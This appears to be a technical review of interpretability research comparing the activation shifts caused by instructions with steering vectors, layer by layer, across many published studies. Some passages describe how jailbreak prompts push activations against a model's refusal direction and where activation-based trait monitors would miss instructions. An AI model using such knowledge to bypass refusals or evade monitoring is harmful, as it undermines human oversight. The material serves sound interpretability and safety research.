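# Comparing prompt-induced activation shifts with steering vectors layer by layer

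## Prompt-induced shifts, steering vectors and how they are compared across layers

Two common ways to change a language model's behavior without retraining it are prompting and activation steering. In prompting, a user or developer adds an instruction to the model's input, such as "be sycophantic" (flatter the user and agree with whatever they say). In activation steering, a developer changes the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers it uses to represent text internally. The developer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model generates its answer, and leaves the prompt unchanged.

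Prompts and steering vectors often push behavior the same way. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested both on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, using multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, roughly the willingness to let humans correct or modify the model. With neither method, the model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. An instruction to be corrigible raised this to 0.79, a steering vector raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93. On sycophancy questions, however, the instruction raised the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.67, while the vector, which was also meant to raise it, lowered it slightly to 0.60.

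Like steering vectors, prompts can only work by changing a model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering that the model carries out itself. If that is right, one can check whether the activation change an instruction causes points in the same direction as the steering vector for the same behavior. A model has dozens of layers, each with its own activations, so the comparison gives a curve with one value per layer.

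### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps one vector, and every layer adds its output to it. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum: the token's embedding, which is the vector the model looks up before any layer has run, plus everything the layers so far have added. A layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. With h_l for the stream after layer l, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum out in full:

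```
h_l = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + (attention_2 + MLP_2) + ... + (attention_l + MLP_l)
```

Activations have the same number of dimensions at every layer because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and vectors can only be added if their dimensions match. A layer can still use a different width internally. An MLP typically expands its input to four times the stream's width before shrinking it again. The stream's width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

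The Llama and Qwen models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) analyzed in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* are pre-norm transformers. In this design, each sublayer receives a copy of the residual stream rescaled by LayerNorm or, more often now, RMSNorm. The sublayer adds its output to the original stream, which is not rescaled, so the stream's norm tends to grow with depth.

Equal width makes it possible to subtract and compare vectors at any layer, but a given direction may not mean the same thing at layer 5 and at layer 25. Panickssery and colleagues extracted vectors for one behavior at every layer and found that vectors from neighboring layers resembled each other, while vectors from distant layers were much less similar. Similarity declined more slowly in the second half of the model. The safe comparison is therefore between a prompt's effect at one layer and a steering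 vector from that same layer.

Some recent models have several parallel residual streams instead of a single running sum. In the design that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, learned matrices mix these streams from layer to layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to such models. To compare prompt-induced shifts with steering vectors in these models, researchers would first have to choose which stream, or mixture of streams, to record.

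### The shift that a prompt causes

Take a set of ordinary inputs x, run each one through the model with and without the instruction, and average the difference at layer l:

```
d_l = mean over inputs x of [ h_l(instruction + x) - h_l(x) ]
```

This is the prompt-induced shift. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed it for formatting instructions. One of their pairs consists of "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and the same request with an instruction to use valid JSON, a data format. They recorded the stream at the last token of the input. Averaging the shift over many requests removes most of the content specific to Messi and leaves the instruction's effect.

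The formula doesn't specify the readout position, which is the token whose activations are recorded. Heyman and Vandeputte record response tokens. They let the model answer under the instruction, then feed it the same answer after the plain prompt and subtract the activations token by token, so that only the preceding context differs. In Llama-3.2-3B, at layer 16, the shift toward sycophancy was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others. A single d_l averages over that variation, and adding the same steering vector at every token ignores it.

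Because the stream is a running sum, d_l is an accumulated shift that contains the instruction's total effect on layers 1 through l. Heyman and Vandeputte also define a local shift, the part that one layer adds. To isolate it, they give layer l the activations that the instruction has already altered, but swap the instruction's own tokens for uninstructed ones, and see what is missing from the layer's output. Subtracting d_(l-1) from d_l would not isolate the local shift, because that difference also includes whatever layer l computes from the changes made in earlier layers.

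### Two recipes for a steering vector

A steering vector is usually a difference in means, which is the average activation over examples that show a behavior minus the average over examples that don't.

```
v_l = mean of h_l over examples with the behavior - mean of h_l over examples without it
```

Methods for computing steering vectors differ in where their examples come from. Contrastive Activation Addition, the 2023 method of Panickssery and colleagues, uses two-option multiple-choice questions. One question in the corrigibility set asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks in more slang. The researchers make two copies of each question and append the letter of the corrigible answer to one and the letter of the other answer to the second, so the copies differ in a single token. They record the residual stream at that letter, subtract the second copy's activations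 from the first's, and average the differences over hundreds of pairs to get the steering vector. To steer the model, they multiply this vector by a chosen number and add it to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt.

The procedure in Persona Vectors (Chen et al., 2025) starts from a plain-language description of a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs no other input and runs automatically. According to Heyman and Vandeputte, the pipeline generates five instructions that elicit the trait, five that elicit its opposite, and 20 extraction questions. Pairing every instruction with every question gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 for its opposite, and sampling ten responses per prompt gives 1,000 responses for each. A second language model then judges how strongly each response shows the trait, so that researchers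 can drop the responses where the instruction failed.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, adapted the method to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. For the last steps, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens of each response and then took the difference in means, separately at each of the model's 28 layers.

The choice of recipe matters a great deal for the comparison. A vector from Contrastive Activation Addition comes from answers that the researchers wrote into the text, with no instruction in sight, so it could in principle point anywhere relative to d_l. A persona vector comes from instructions. Subtract the uninstructed activations from both of its averages and the difference stays the same:

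```
v_l = [positive mean - uninstructed mean] - [negative mean - uninstructed mean]
```

The first bracket is close to the prompt-induced shift of a positive instruction, but not identical, because the responses also differ in wording. Some agreement between d_l and a persona vector therefore follows from how the two are constructed. In the extreme case, Stolfo and colleagues use d_l itself, scaled to length one, as their steering direction, so a comparison would give perfect agreement at every layer and no information about the model.

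### Agreement and projection

Two measures are common. Agreement is the cosine similarity between the prompt-induced shift and the steering vector, which depends only on their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Projection is the length of the shift along the steering vector.

```
agreement:   cos(d_l, v_l) = (d_l · v_l) / (|d_l| |v_l|)
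projection:  (d_l · v_l) / |v_l|
```

Here d_l · v_l is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results), and |v_l| is the length of v_l.

Suppose a stream had only two dimensions. An instruction moves the activations for one input from (1, 2) to (5, 3), a shift of (4, 1), and for another input from (2, 4) to (4, 3), a shift of (2, -1). The average shift is d = (3, 0). Examples with the behavior have mean activation (6, 5) and examples without it have (2, 2), so the steering vector is v = (4, 3). The dot product of d and v is 3 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 12, and their lengths are 3 and 5. Agreement is therefore 12 / 15 = 0.8, and projection is 12 / 5 = 2.4.

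Now suppose that every activation is twice as large at a later layer, so d = (6, 0) and v = (8, 6). Agreement is still 0.8, but projection has doubled to 4.8, although the relation between the prompt and the vector has not changed. Sun and Zhang use the dot product without dividing by |v_l|. This only changes the units at the one layer they study, but across layers the curve would also depend on the length of the steering vector, and the dot product in the example would go from 12 to 48.

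In two dimensions, two random directions can easily have a cosine of 0.8. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.2 would be much higher than expected by chance if activations were spread evenly over all directions.

Plotting either measure against depth gives a layer profile. Cosines are common in this literature but are taken between different things, so it helps to check what a published profile compares. A peak in one kind of profile is not evidence of a peak in another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "directional agreement" to mean the cosine between a steering vector and each of the individual differences that went into it. This measures how consistent the training examples are and involves no separate prompt. Csordás and colleagues plot the cosine between a layer's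 output and the residual stream it is added to, which involves no steering vector.

### What the curve might mean

In the usual description of the agreement profile, the cosine between the prompt-induced shift and the steering vector is low in early layers, peaks somewhere in the middle, and drops near the output. This description needs to be checked against measurements, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

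The closest precedent is *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which studied jailbreaks, modified prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. At each layer, the study compared the average activation change caused by successful jailbreaks with the reverse of the refusal direction, using cosine similarity. The refusal direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts. In three models, the similarity was high and had already emerged by the intermediate layers. This is consistent with similarity rising across layers, but it doesn't show whether the similarity then peaks and falls, or whether an ordinary instruction such as "be sycophantic" produces the same pattern as a jailbreak.

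If the full shape does hold up, it could be because middle layers contain a representation of the behavior that prompts activate and steering vectors imitate, while early layers have not yet formed it and late layers have converted it into predictions of particular words. Some independent evidence supports this. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations separate by behavior only from about a third of the way through the model, and for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 the separation appeared abruptly at layer 10. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies how models choose which software tool to call. The difference in hidden states between two requests lay partly along the steering direction, and transplanting only that part from one run into the other recovered 30–84% of the effect of transplanting the whole difference. So natural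 inputs and steering vectors can share a direction that affects the output, though the shared part rarely accounts for the whole effect.

The shape could also come from the procedure. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and changed only the activations used to build the vector, by varying the source text and the readout position. In three models and four families of tasks, this substantially changed steering success. If that choice alone decides whether a vector works, it can presumably also change the vector's cosine with a prompt-induced shift, and there is no reason to expect the change to be equal at every layer. Growing activation norms and the choice of normalization could also produce the shape.

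If prompts and vectors share a representation, the middle-layer peak should remain when the readout position, example set or measure changes, and removing the shared direction should weaken the instruction's effect on behavior. If the procedure produces the peak, the peak should move or disappear when these choices change.

The answer matters to anyone choosing a steering layer. The standard method is a sweep, which means steering at one layer after another to see where behavior changes most. Panickssery and colleagues swept all layers and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), *Persona Vectors* reported worse results from early layers. Early-layer steering was also more erratic in the 2026 paper's own experiments. A layer profile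 needs no steered generations, so it could replace a sweep and use less compute, but only if agreement peaks where steering works. That is doubtful. When Panickssery and colleagues added the smaller model's layer-13 vector at other layers, its effect was even larger at some earlier layers and fell steeply around layer 17. Barez and colleagues likewise note that, for refusal, measuring activations along a direction helps locate relevant representations, but only an intervention tests whether they influence behavior.

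Monitoring depends on the comparison even more directly. A developer can check whether a prompt is pushing a model toward a trait by tracking the projection of its activations onto the trait's vector, but this works only to the extent that prompts move activations along that vector at the layer in question. In Sun and Zhang's games, instructions to be altruistic produced larger projections onto the altruism vector at layer 20, while instructions to be selfish gave projections much like those with no instruction. A monitor built on that vector would detect the altruistic instructions but could easily miss the selfish ones.

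## What published layer-by-layer comparisons found

Researchers seem to rarely compare a prompt's effect with a steering vector at every layer. They more often compare extracted directions with each other, such as a refusal direction with a harmfulness direction. This gives only indirect evidence about the agreement profile, because it can show whether related directions become less similar near the output, but not whether an instruction moves activations along a particular steering vector. Many of the curves are also published as figures, with few values in the text.

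### Shifts caused by prompts

The most direct comparison is in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, a 2024 jailbreak study by Yu and colleagues. They read activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it at the last token of the user's message, where they assume the model decides whether to refuse. They built the refusal direction, r_l, from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions. To get the prompt-induced shift, a_l, they applied four kinds of adversarial prompt to 400 harmful requests from another dataset and kept only the cases where the model complied. Since r_l points toward harmful prompts and a jailbreak should push the other way, agreement is the cosine between a_l and -r_l.

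In all three models, the shifts from all four kinds of prompt aligned well with the reversed refusal direction at every layer except the earliest ones, so the alignment did rise early. In two-dimensional plots of individual prompts, the adversarial versions also moved closer to the harmless instructions through the upper layers. Yu and colleagues don't describe a peak in the middle layers or a fall near the output. The curves could still contain a mild decline, but not one large enough to end the alignment.

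As a baseline, they pooled the harmful and harmless prompts, split them randomly into two groups, and used the difference between the groups' means in place of the refusal direction. This is a stricter test than a random vector because real activations are not spread evenly across directions, and differences between real prompts can align by chance. On average, the similarity was significantly higher with the refusal direction than with this baseline.

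The random split does not account for the starting point that a_l and -r_l share, which is the average activation for harmful requests. If the averages for harmful, harmless and adversarial prompts were all equally far from one another, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two vectors would then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even though the adversarial prompts would be no closer to the harmless prompts than the original requests were. The baseline would stay near zero because a difference between two random groups does not have this shared starting point. A cosine around 0.5 would therefore be weak evidence that jailbreaks make harmful requests resemble harmless ones. Keeping only successful jailbreaks probably raises the similarity too, since the failed ones may have moved activations less in this direction.

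For ordinary instructions, the closest thing to a direct profile comes from *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). It describes a tool meant to show people who design their own chatbots, before they start chatting, which traits a system prompt would produce. A system prompt is an instruction that configures the model before the conversation begins. Karny et al. extracted persona vectors for eight traits from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaging activations over the tokens of each response. To pick a layer, they had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five intensity levels. They recorded the activations at the last token of each system prompt, projected them onto the persona vector at every layer, and fitted a straight line between the requested level and the projection.

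The paper's measure is R², the share of the variation in the projections that the requested level explains. Averaged over the traits, R² was highest at layer 20 of 26, by the paper's count. It was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

Karny and colleagues project the activations themselves, not the shift from an uninstructed run. R² is the same either way, because subtracting the same uninstructed activation from every prompt changes every projection by the same amount. Doubling every activation at a layer also leaves R² unchanged, so larger activations in later layers alone cannot explain why the best layer is so late.

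But R² can be high even when agreement is low. Suppose the persona vector points along (0, 1), and five prompts asking for levels 1 to 5 of a trait shift the activations by (10, 1), (10, 2), and so on up to (10, 5). The projections onto the vector are exactly 1 to 5, so R² is 1. Yet most of each shift is at right angles to the vector, so agreement ranges from only 0.10 to 0.45. The requested level is easiest to read off along the persona vector at layer 20, but the prompt-induced shift and the vector may be most closely aligned at a different layer.

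Identifying the best layer also doesn't establish the shape of the curve, since layer 20 could be a sharp peak or one end of a plateau. With 25 prompts per trait, neighboring layers might differ by little more than noise. Shorter prompts gave larger projections than longer ones with equivalent content, and the scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences.

Heyman and Vandeputte also used ordinary trait instructions, but their layer profiles show only the length of the shift, not its direction. They covered three traits in two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B. In absolute terms, both the accumulated shift and the local shift were larger in later layers, but the local shift grew unevenly. Layers where the instruction had almost no local effect except on the first few tokens of the question alternated with layers where it had more. In eight of the nine combinations of model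 and trait, the last layer with a large local shift, or the layer right after it, was the one that *Persona Vectors* had selected for steering. The accumulated shift also began to level off around there. So an instruction seems to have much of its effect on the activations by the layer where steering is most effective. This would fit a peak in agreement at the middle layers or a plateau equally well.

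### Persona directions that settle and stay

*Persona Vectors* selected layer 20 as the steering layer for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) report that persona directions stop changing from layer to layer at that same layer. They extracted vectors for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using neutral prompts as the contrast and reading activations at all response tokens. They then took the cosine between vectors from different layers to measure how quickly a persona's direction changes with depth.

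The direction changed gradually in early layers, then turned sharply at a single attention sublayer, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama. After that it stayed nearly constant to the final layer. This pattern appeared for all six personas but not for ordinary text.

This evidence is indirect, because no separate prompt is involved, but it counts against a fall in agreement in the late layers. A persona vector is close to a prompt-induced shift, so if it keeps its direction through the late layers, the shift caused by an instruction to adopt the persona should keep agreeing with it. The direction may be stable partly because the sublayers past the turning point added no consistent new direction. Their contributions were mostly at right angles to each other, so the old direction persisted in the running sum.

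The sharp turn appears to be real. Izawa and colleagues added persona vectors to the output of one sublayer at a time, and the persona became much stronger only at the attention sublayer where the direction turned (for hallucination in Qwen, at layer 19 instead of 20). They then scored the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, by how much each contributed to the sublayer's persona vector. Three heads stood out in each model. Steering only these "style modulation heads" changed the persona with less damage to the text's coherence than steering the whole residual stream.

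### Three kinds of sycophancy

"Be sycophantic" can mean several things, and the shifts for different versions may not line up equally well at every layer. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, wrote three persona prompts for Gemma-2-9B-it, each describing someone who agrees with others for a different reason: to preserve harmony, win approval or avoid conflict. They combined each persona with 948 situations involving social pressure and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. They then subtracted the activations for the same situation with a neutral persona. The results are prompt-induced shifts, except that the baseline is a neutral instruction rather than no instruction.

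Subtracting the neutral activations was essential. Before the subtraction, the activations for two different personas in the same situation had a cosine of about 0.99, because the content of the situation dominated them. Afterward, the average shifts at layer 18 had a cosine of 0.87 for harmony and conflict avoidance, 0.75 for harmony and approval, and 0.63 for approval and conflict avoidance. The triangle problem applies here too, since all three shifts start from the same neutral activations. Three unrelated personas, all equally far from each other and from the neutral one, would have pairwise cosines of 0.5, so 0.63 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

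Jain and colleagues recorded activations at six of the model's 42 layers, between layers 14 and 34. For each persona, they found the 50 main directions along which its shifts varied. They then counted how many directions each pair of personas shared, treating two directions as shared if their cosine similarity was above 0.9. For harmony and conflict avoidance, the count rose from 17 at layer 18 to 37 at layer 34. A figure caption in the same paper puts the overlap at layer 34 at 100%, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but both figures show an increase. Approval and conflict avoidance were the least aligned pair at every recorded layer.

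The personas were most distinct at layer 18, a little before the middle of the model and roughly where the usual description would put the highest agreement between prompt-induced shifts and steering vectors. This doesn't strictly contradict that description, because these curves compare prompts with other prompts. But a sycophancy vector built from approval-seeking examples and tested on an instruction to avoid conflict could well produce a curve with a dip in the middle.

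### Opposite trends in one model

Abstention, where a model declines to answer, gives several different curves in a single model. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) extracted three directions from Qwen3-4B, one each for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. For each direction, they wrote 64 pairs of queries that share a template and differ only in the part that calls for abstention. For example, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, but the same question about the 2006 film is not. They recorded activations at the final token and compared the three directions at the same layer.

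The cosine between the ambiguity and knowledge directions rose toward the deeper layers, while the cosine between ambiguity and harmfulness fell. The cosine between knowledge and harmfulness was roughly zero or above at every layer, and relatively high in the middle layers. All three comparisons used the same model, method and readout position, so how the cosine changes across layers depends heavily on which two behaviors one compares.

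In the text, Itai and colleagues give cosines of 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, 0.19 between knowledge and harmfulness, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmfulness. These values compare each behavior's most effective steering vector, and they are not points on the curves because the vectors come from different layers (17, 19 and 20). Random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the vectors are more similar than chance would predict, but still not very similar.

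Steering vectors computed by two different methods for the same trait usually agree closely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition with vectors from logistic regression, which trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses its weights as the direction. The cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in a Llama and a Qwen model and for honesty in the Llama model, but only 0.80 for honesty in the Qwen model. A prompt-induced shift with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to one of the Qwen honesty vectors therefore matches it about as well as the other method's vector does.

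### A full rise, peak and fall

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the cosine similarity between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B rose to a peak around layer 12, then dropped through layers 20 to 28. The comparison did not involve a separate prompt.

Both directions are differences in means between the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and they differ only in the token at which activations are read. The harmfulness direction is read at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction at a later token in the chat template, the fixed text that the software puts around each message. Changing the token was therefore enough to produce a peak and a late fall. Researchers who record a prompt-induced shift at one token and build the steering vector at another could get the usual curve for the same reason.

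A difference in position doesn't always have this effect. Chua and colleagues also built harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the response. At layer 27, each direction still aligned with its counterpart from the prompt, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular to each other. Late layers in this model seem to separate different concepts and keep each concept's direction fairly stable. That fits the persona vectors of Izawa and colleagues, which stayed constant through the late layers of the same model.

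Fine-tuning can also change the fall, so the architecture alone doesn't fix it. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model to bring harmfulness and refusal together in layers 25 to 28, the cosine rose there, peaked at layer 27 and stayed elevated in the layers after that.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found the reverse pattern in steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. It tracked how the shift caused by such a vector changed through later layers. In the layer after the vector was added, the shifts were closely aligned with one another, with cosines of at least 0.8. They then became less aligned, though never below 0.3, and more aligned again in later layers. By the final layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average shifts from vectors added at different depths had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, except for the shift from a vector added at the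 last layer, which had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest. Apart from that exception, the effects of steering became more alike with depth, much as happened with two of the sycophancy prompts.

### How much of the usual description holds up

The early rise has the best support, because the jailbreak comparison shows it directly in three models.

The middle peak is much less certain. Only Chua and colleagues report one outright, and theirs comes from comparing two extracted directions. Other studies single out a layer where persona directions turn, where a trait's requested level is easiest to read, or where sycophancy prompts differ most. The reported layers range from about 38% of the model's depth for the harmfulness and refusal peak to 77% for the best layer in *Neural Transparency*, which is closer to the end than to the middle.

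The evidence is mostly against a late-layer fall in alignment. The fall appears between directions for different things, such as harmfulness and refusal, or ambiguity and harmfulness. Where both sides of the comparison concern the same persona or kind of behavior, alignment mostly lasts or even grows. But a drop confined to the last few layers could easily go unnoticed, because Jain and colleagues stopped eight layers before the end, and Itai and colleagues left out the final layer's output. They note that earlier work on refusal also excluded late layers, to avoid directions that merely reflect the output tokens.

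None of these studies plots the cosine, at each layer, between the activation shift from an ordinary instruction and a steering vector for the same trait. For a prompt like "be sycophantic", the usual claim that this cosine rises, peaks and then falls across layers is therefore mostly extrapolated from results on jailbreaks and from comparisons between extracted directions.

| Study | What it compares | Early rise | Middle peak | Late fall |
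|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Jailbreak shift and reversed refusal direction (direct) | Yes | None described | None described; alignment lasts |
| Karny and colleagues | Requested trait level and projection onto persona vector (direct, but not a cosine) | Unclear | Best layer at 77% of depth | Unclear |
| Izawa and colleagues | Persona vectors from different layers (indirect) | Gradual change, then a sharp turn | No, a plateau | No |
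| Jain and colleagues | Shifts from harmony and conflict-avoidance prompts (indirect) | Not measured before layer 14 | No | No, rises to layer 34 of 42 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and knowledge directions (indirect) | Rises toward deeper layers | No | No |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and harmfulness directions (indirect) | No | No | Yes |
| Itai and colleagues | Knowledge and harmfulness directions (indirect) | Unclear | Relatively high in the middle | Unclear |
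| Chua and colleagues | Harmfulness and refusal directions at different tokens (indirect) | Yes | Yes, around layer 12 of 32 | Yes |
| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Shifts caused by trained steering vectors (indirect) | No, falls | No | No, rises |

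## Choosing the vectors, the tokens and the layers to compare

Before computing cosine similarities, researchers have to decide which tokens to read activations from, what text the model processes, how to build the steering vector, and whether to use a separate vector for each layer. These choices affect the agreement profile for an instruction such as "be sycophantic", and some of them can produce a middle-layer peak on their own.

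### The readout position

Reading activations at the last token of the prompt takes the least compute, because the model doesn't have to generate anything. This token is usually part of the chat template and therefore the same with and without the instruction, so any difference in its activations comes from information that attention brought in from earlier tokens.

Averaging over the whole prompt is riskier because the instruction's tokens exist in only one of the two runs, so the average mixes the instruction's wording into the shift. Averaging over just the tokens that both runs share avoids this, but it works only if the instruction comes first. Information in these models flows from earlier tokens to later ones and never backward, so an instruction placed after the question leaves the question's activations unchanged.

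A mean over the response covers the tokens where the behavior occurs and where developers usually add steering vectors. It takes more work, because someone has to write the response or have the model generate it.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* measured how the choice of text and tokens affects steering. For each of 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer, the researchers built vectors from three kinds of text: an instruction and a question, the same text plus an answer showing the behavior, or the answer alone. They used activations from the last token or the mean over all tokens. A steered output counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. Each score is the best result over the same grid of layers and steering strengths.

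| Text | Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
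| Answer only | Mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The last token works better than the mean when the text stops before the answer, but the mean works better when the text includes both prompt and answer. According to the paper, this is because activations are most useful for steering when the model is about to produce the behavior, and the last token of a finished answer comes too late for that. To test this, the researchers took the vectors from prompt-and-answer means and removed the direction they had found just before the answer. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so those vectors worked partly because they contained that direction.

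Choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the scores could inflate them, but the main difference also appeared on held-out questions. The last prompt token scored higher than the answer-only mean on those questions by 0.20 in Llama, 0.29 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma. None of the six rows in the grid exactly matches the common persona-vector method, which averages over response tokens only and keeps the instruction in the context.

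Even neighboring tokens can give very different results. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, built vectors for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B from four adjacent template tokens at the end of the prompt. With vectors from the token that opens the assistant's header, they could steer toward 74.5% of fears, such as a fear of marriage, but with vectors from the next three tokens, only 9% to 12%. For moods, the opening token gave 72.5% and the token that closes the header gave 99%. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also notes that the number of template tokens differs from model to model, so "the third token from the end" can be a different part of the template in each model, and two profiles read there aren't comparable.

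At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues pick the token that attends most strongly to the instruction. This raised average success to 78.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best fixed token. The method works well for building steering vectors, but it is a poor choice for a layer profile because the curve can jump wherever the selected token changes.

These results concern steering success, but the readout position also changes a vector's direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some prompts ended with an answer filled in, and others stopped just before it. Vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.86 when both came from prompts with filled-in answers, 0.32 to 0.44 when neither did, and as low as 0.07 when only one did. No prompt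 type steered consistently better than the others. If the shift comes from the end of the prompt and the vector comes from an answer token, low agreement may only mean that the model was computing different things at those two tokens.

It is safest to read the shift and the vector at the same kind of token. A mismatch can also change the shape of the layer profile, since the only full rise, peak and fall in the published comparisons came from reading the same prompts at two different tokens. Plotting the profile for at least two readout positions would show whether a peak depends on the position.

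### The response text

When reading activations at response tokens, researchers also have to choose between letting the model generate its own response in each run, with and without the instruction, and giving it the same fixed response in both.

Comparing separate answers is closer to how people use models. *SYNC* (2026) builds persona vectors from them, on the grounds that a persona belongs to the whole response rather than to any single token. Differences in wording that recur from pair to pair remain after averaging over many pairs, which is supposed to cancel everything the two responses have in common. If sycophantic answers keep opening with praise for the question, the average shift will include the activations for those words.

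The difference can be in content as well as style. For its honesty vectors, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* had the model play a character who had made a specific mistake, and instructed it either to report truthfully or to deflect. Only the honest answers disclose the mistake, so the two sets of activations also differ in which facts the text mentions.

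Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, kept the response text fixed. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote each response once under a neutral system prompt. It then processed that response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. A hash check confirmed that the response tokens were identical, so the remaining difference comes from the system prompt's description of the speaker.

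That difference can still include style. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions for persona and another for style, and the two sets overlapped by 0.182, where 1 is complete overlap and about 0.0016 is chance. Using fixed text also means that at least one run has to process a response its prompt would probably not have produced. For example, a neutral answer is out of character for a reckless speaker, and the shift might weaken as the response goes on.

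Researchers don't have to choose blindly, because they can split the shift from separate answers into two parts. Let y be the answer to the plain prompt x, let y' be the answer under the instruction, and let h_l be the average activation over the response tokens:

```
h_l(instruction + x, y') - h_l(x, y)
    = [ h_l(instruction + x, y') - h_l(x, y') ]    effect of the instruction on fixed text
    + [ h_l(x, y') - h_l(x, y) ]                   effect of the different wording
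```

This requires only one extra run, with the instructed answer after the plain prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte computed their shifts with the instructed answer in both runs, so those shifts correspond to the instruction part alone.

The two parts differ most at the start of the model. Before the first layer runs, the stream contains only token embeddings, so the instruction part is exactly zero but the wording part is already present. If the steering vector also comes from separate answers, the same frequently used words contribute to both the prompt-induced shift and the steering vector, and the two can agree closely even at the embeddings. High agreement there is therefore a sign of shared vocabulary.

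Matching the text may also produce better steering vectors. In another experiment in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, the prompts contained an instruction, three worked examples, and a question with a half-finished answer. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted those for the same question and half-finished answer without the instruction or worked examples. Used as a steering vector, this prompt-induced shift had an average success rate of 0.55 to 0.86 across the three models, compared with 0.35 to 0.60 for an ordinary difference between positive and negative examples.

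### The examples and the estimator

A steering vector also depends on the examples used to extract it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for the same personas from descriptions, dialogues and narration. In both models it studied, vectors for the same persona from different kinds of text had cosines below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 between a prompt's activation shift and a persona vector would therefore be higher than the cosines between these vectors, even though it would look mediocre on its own.

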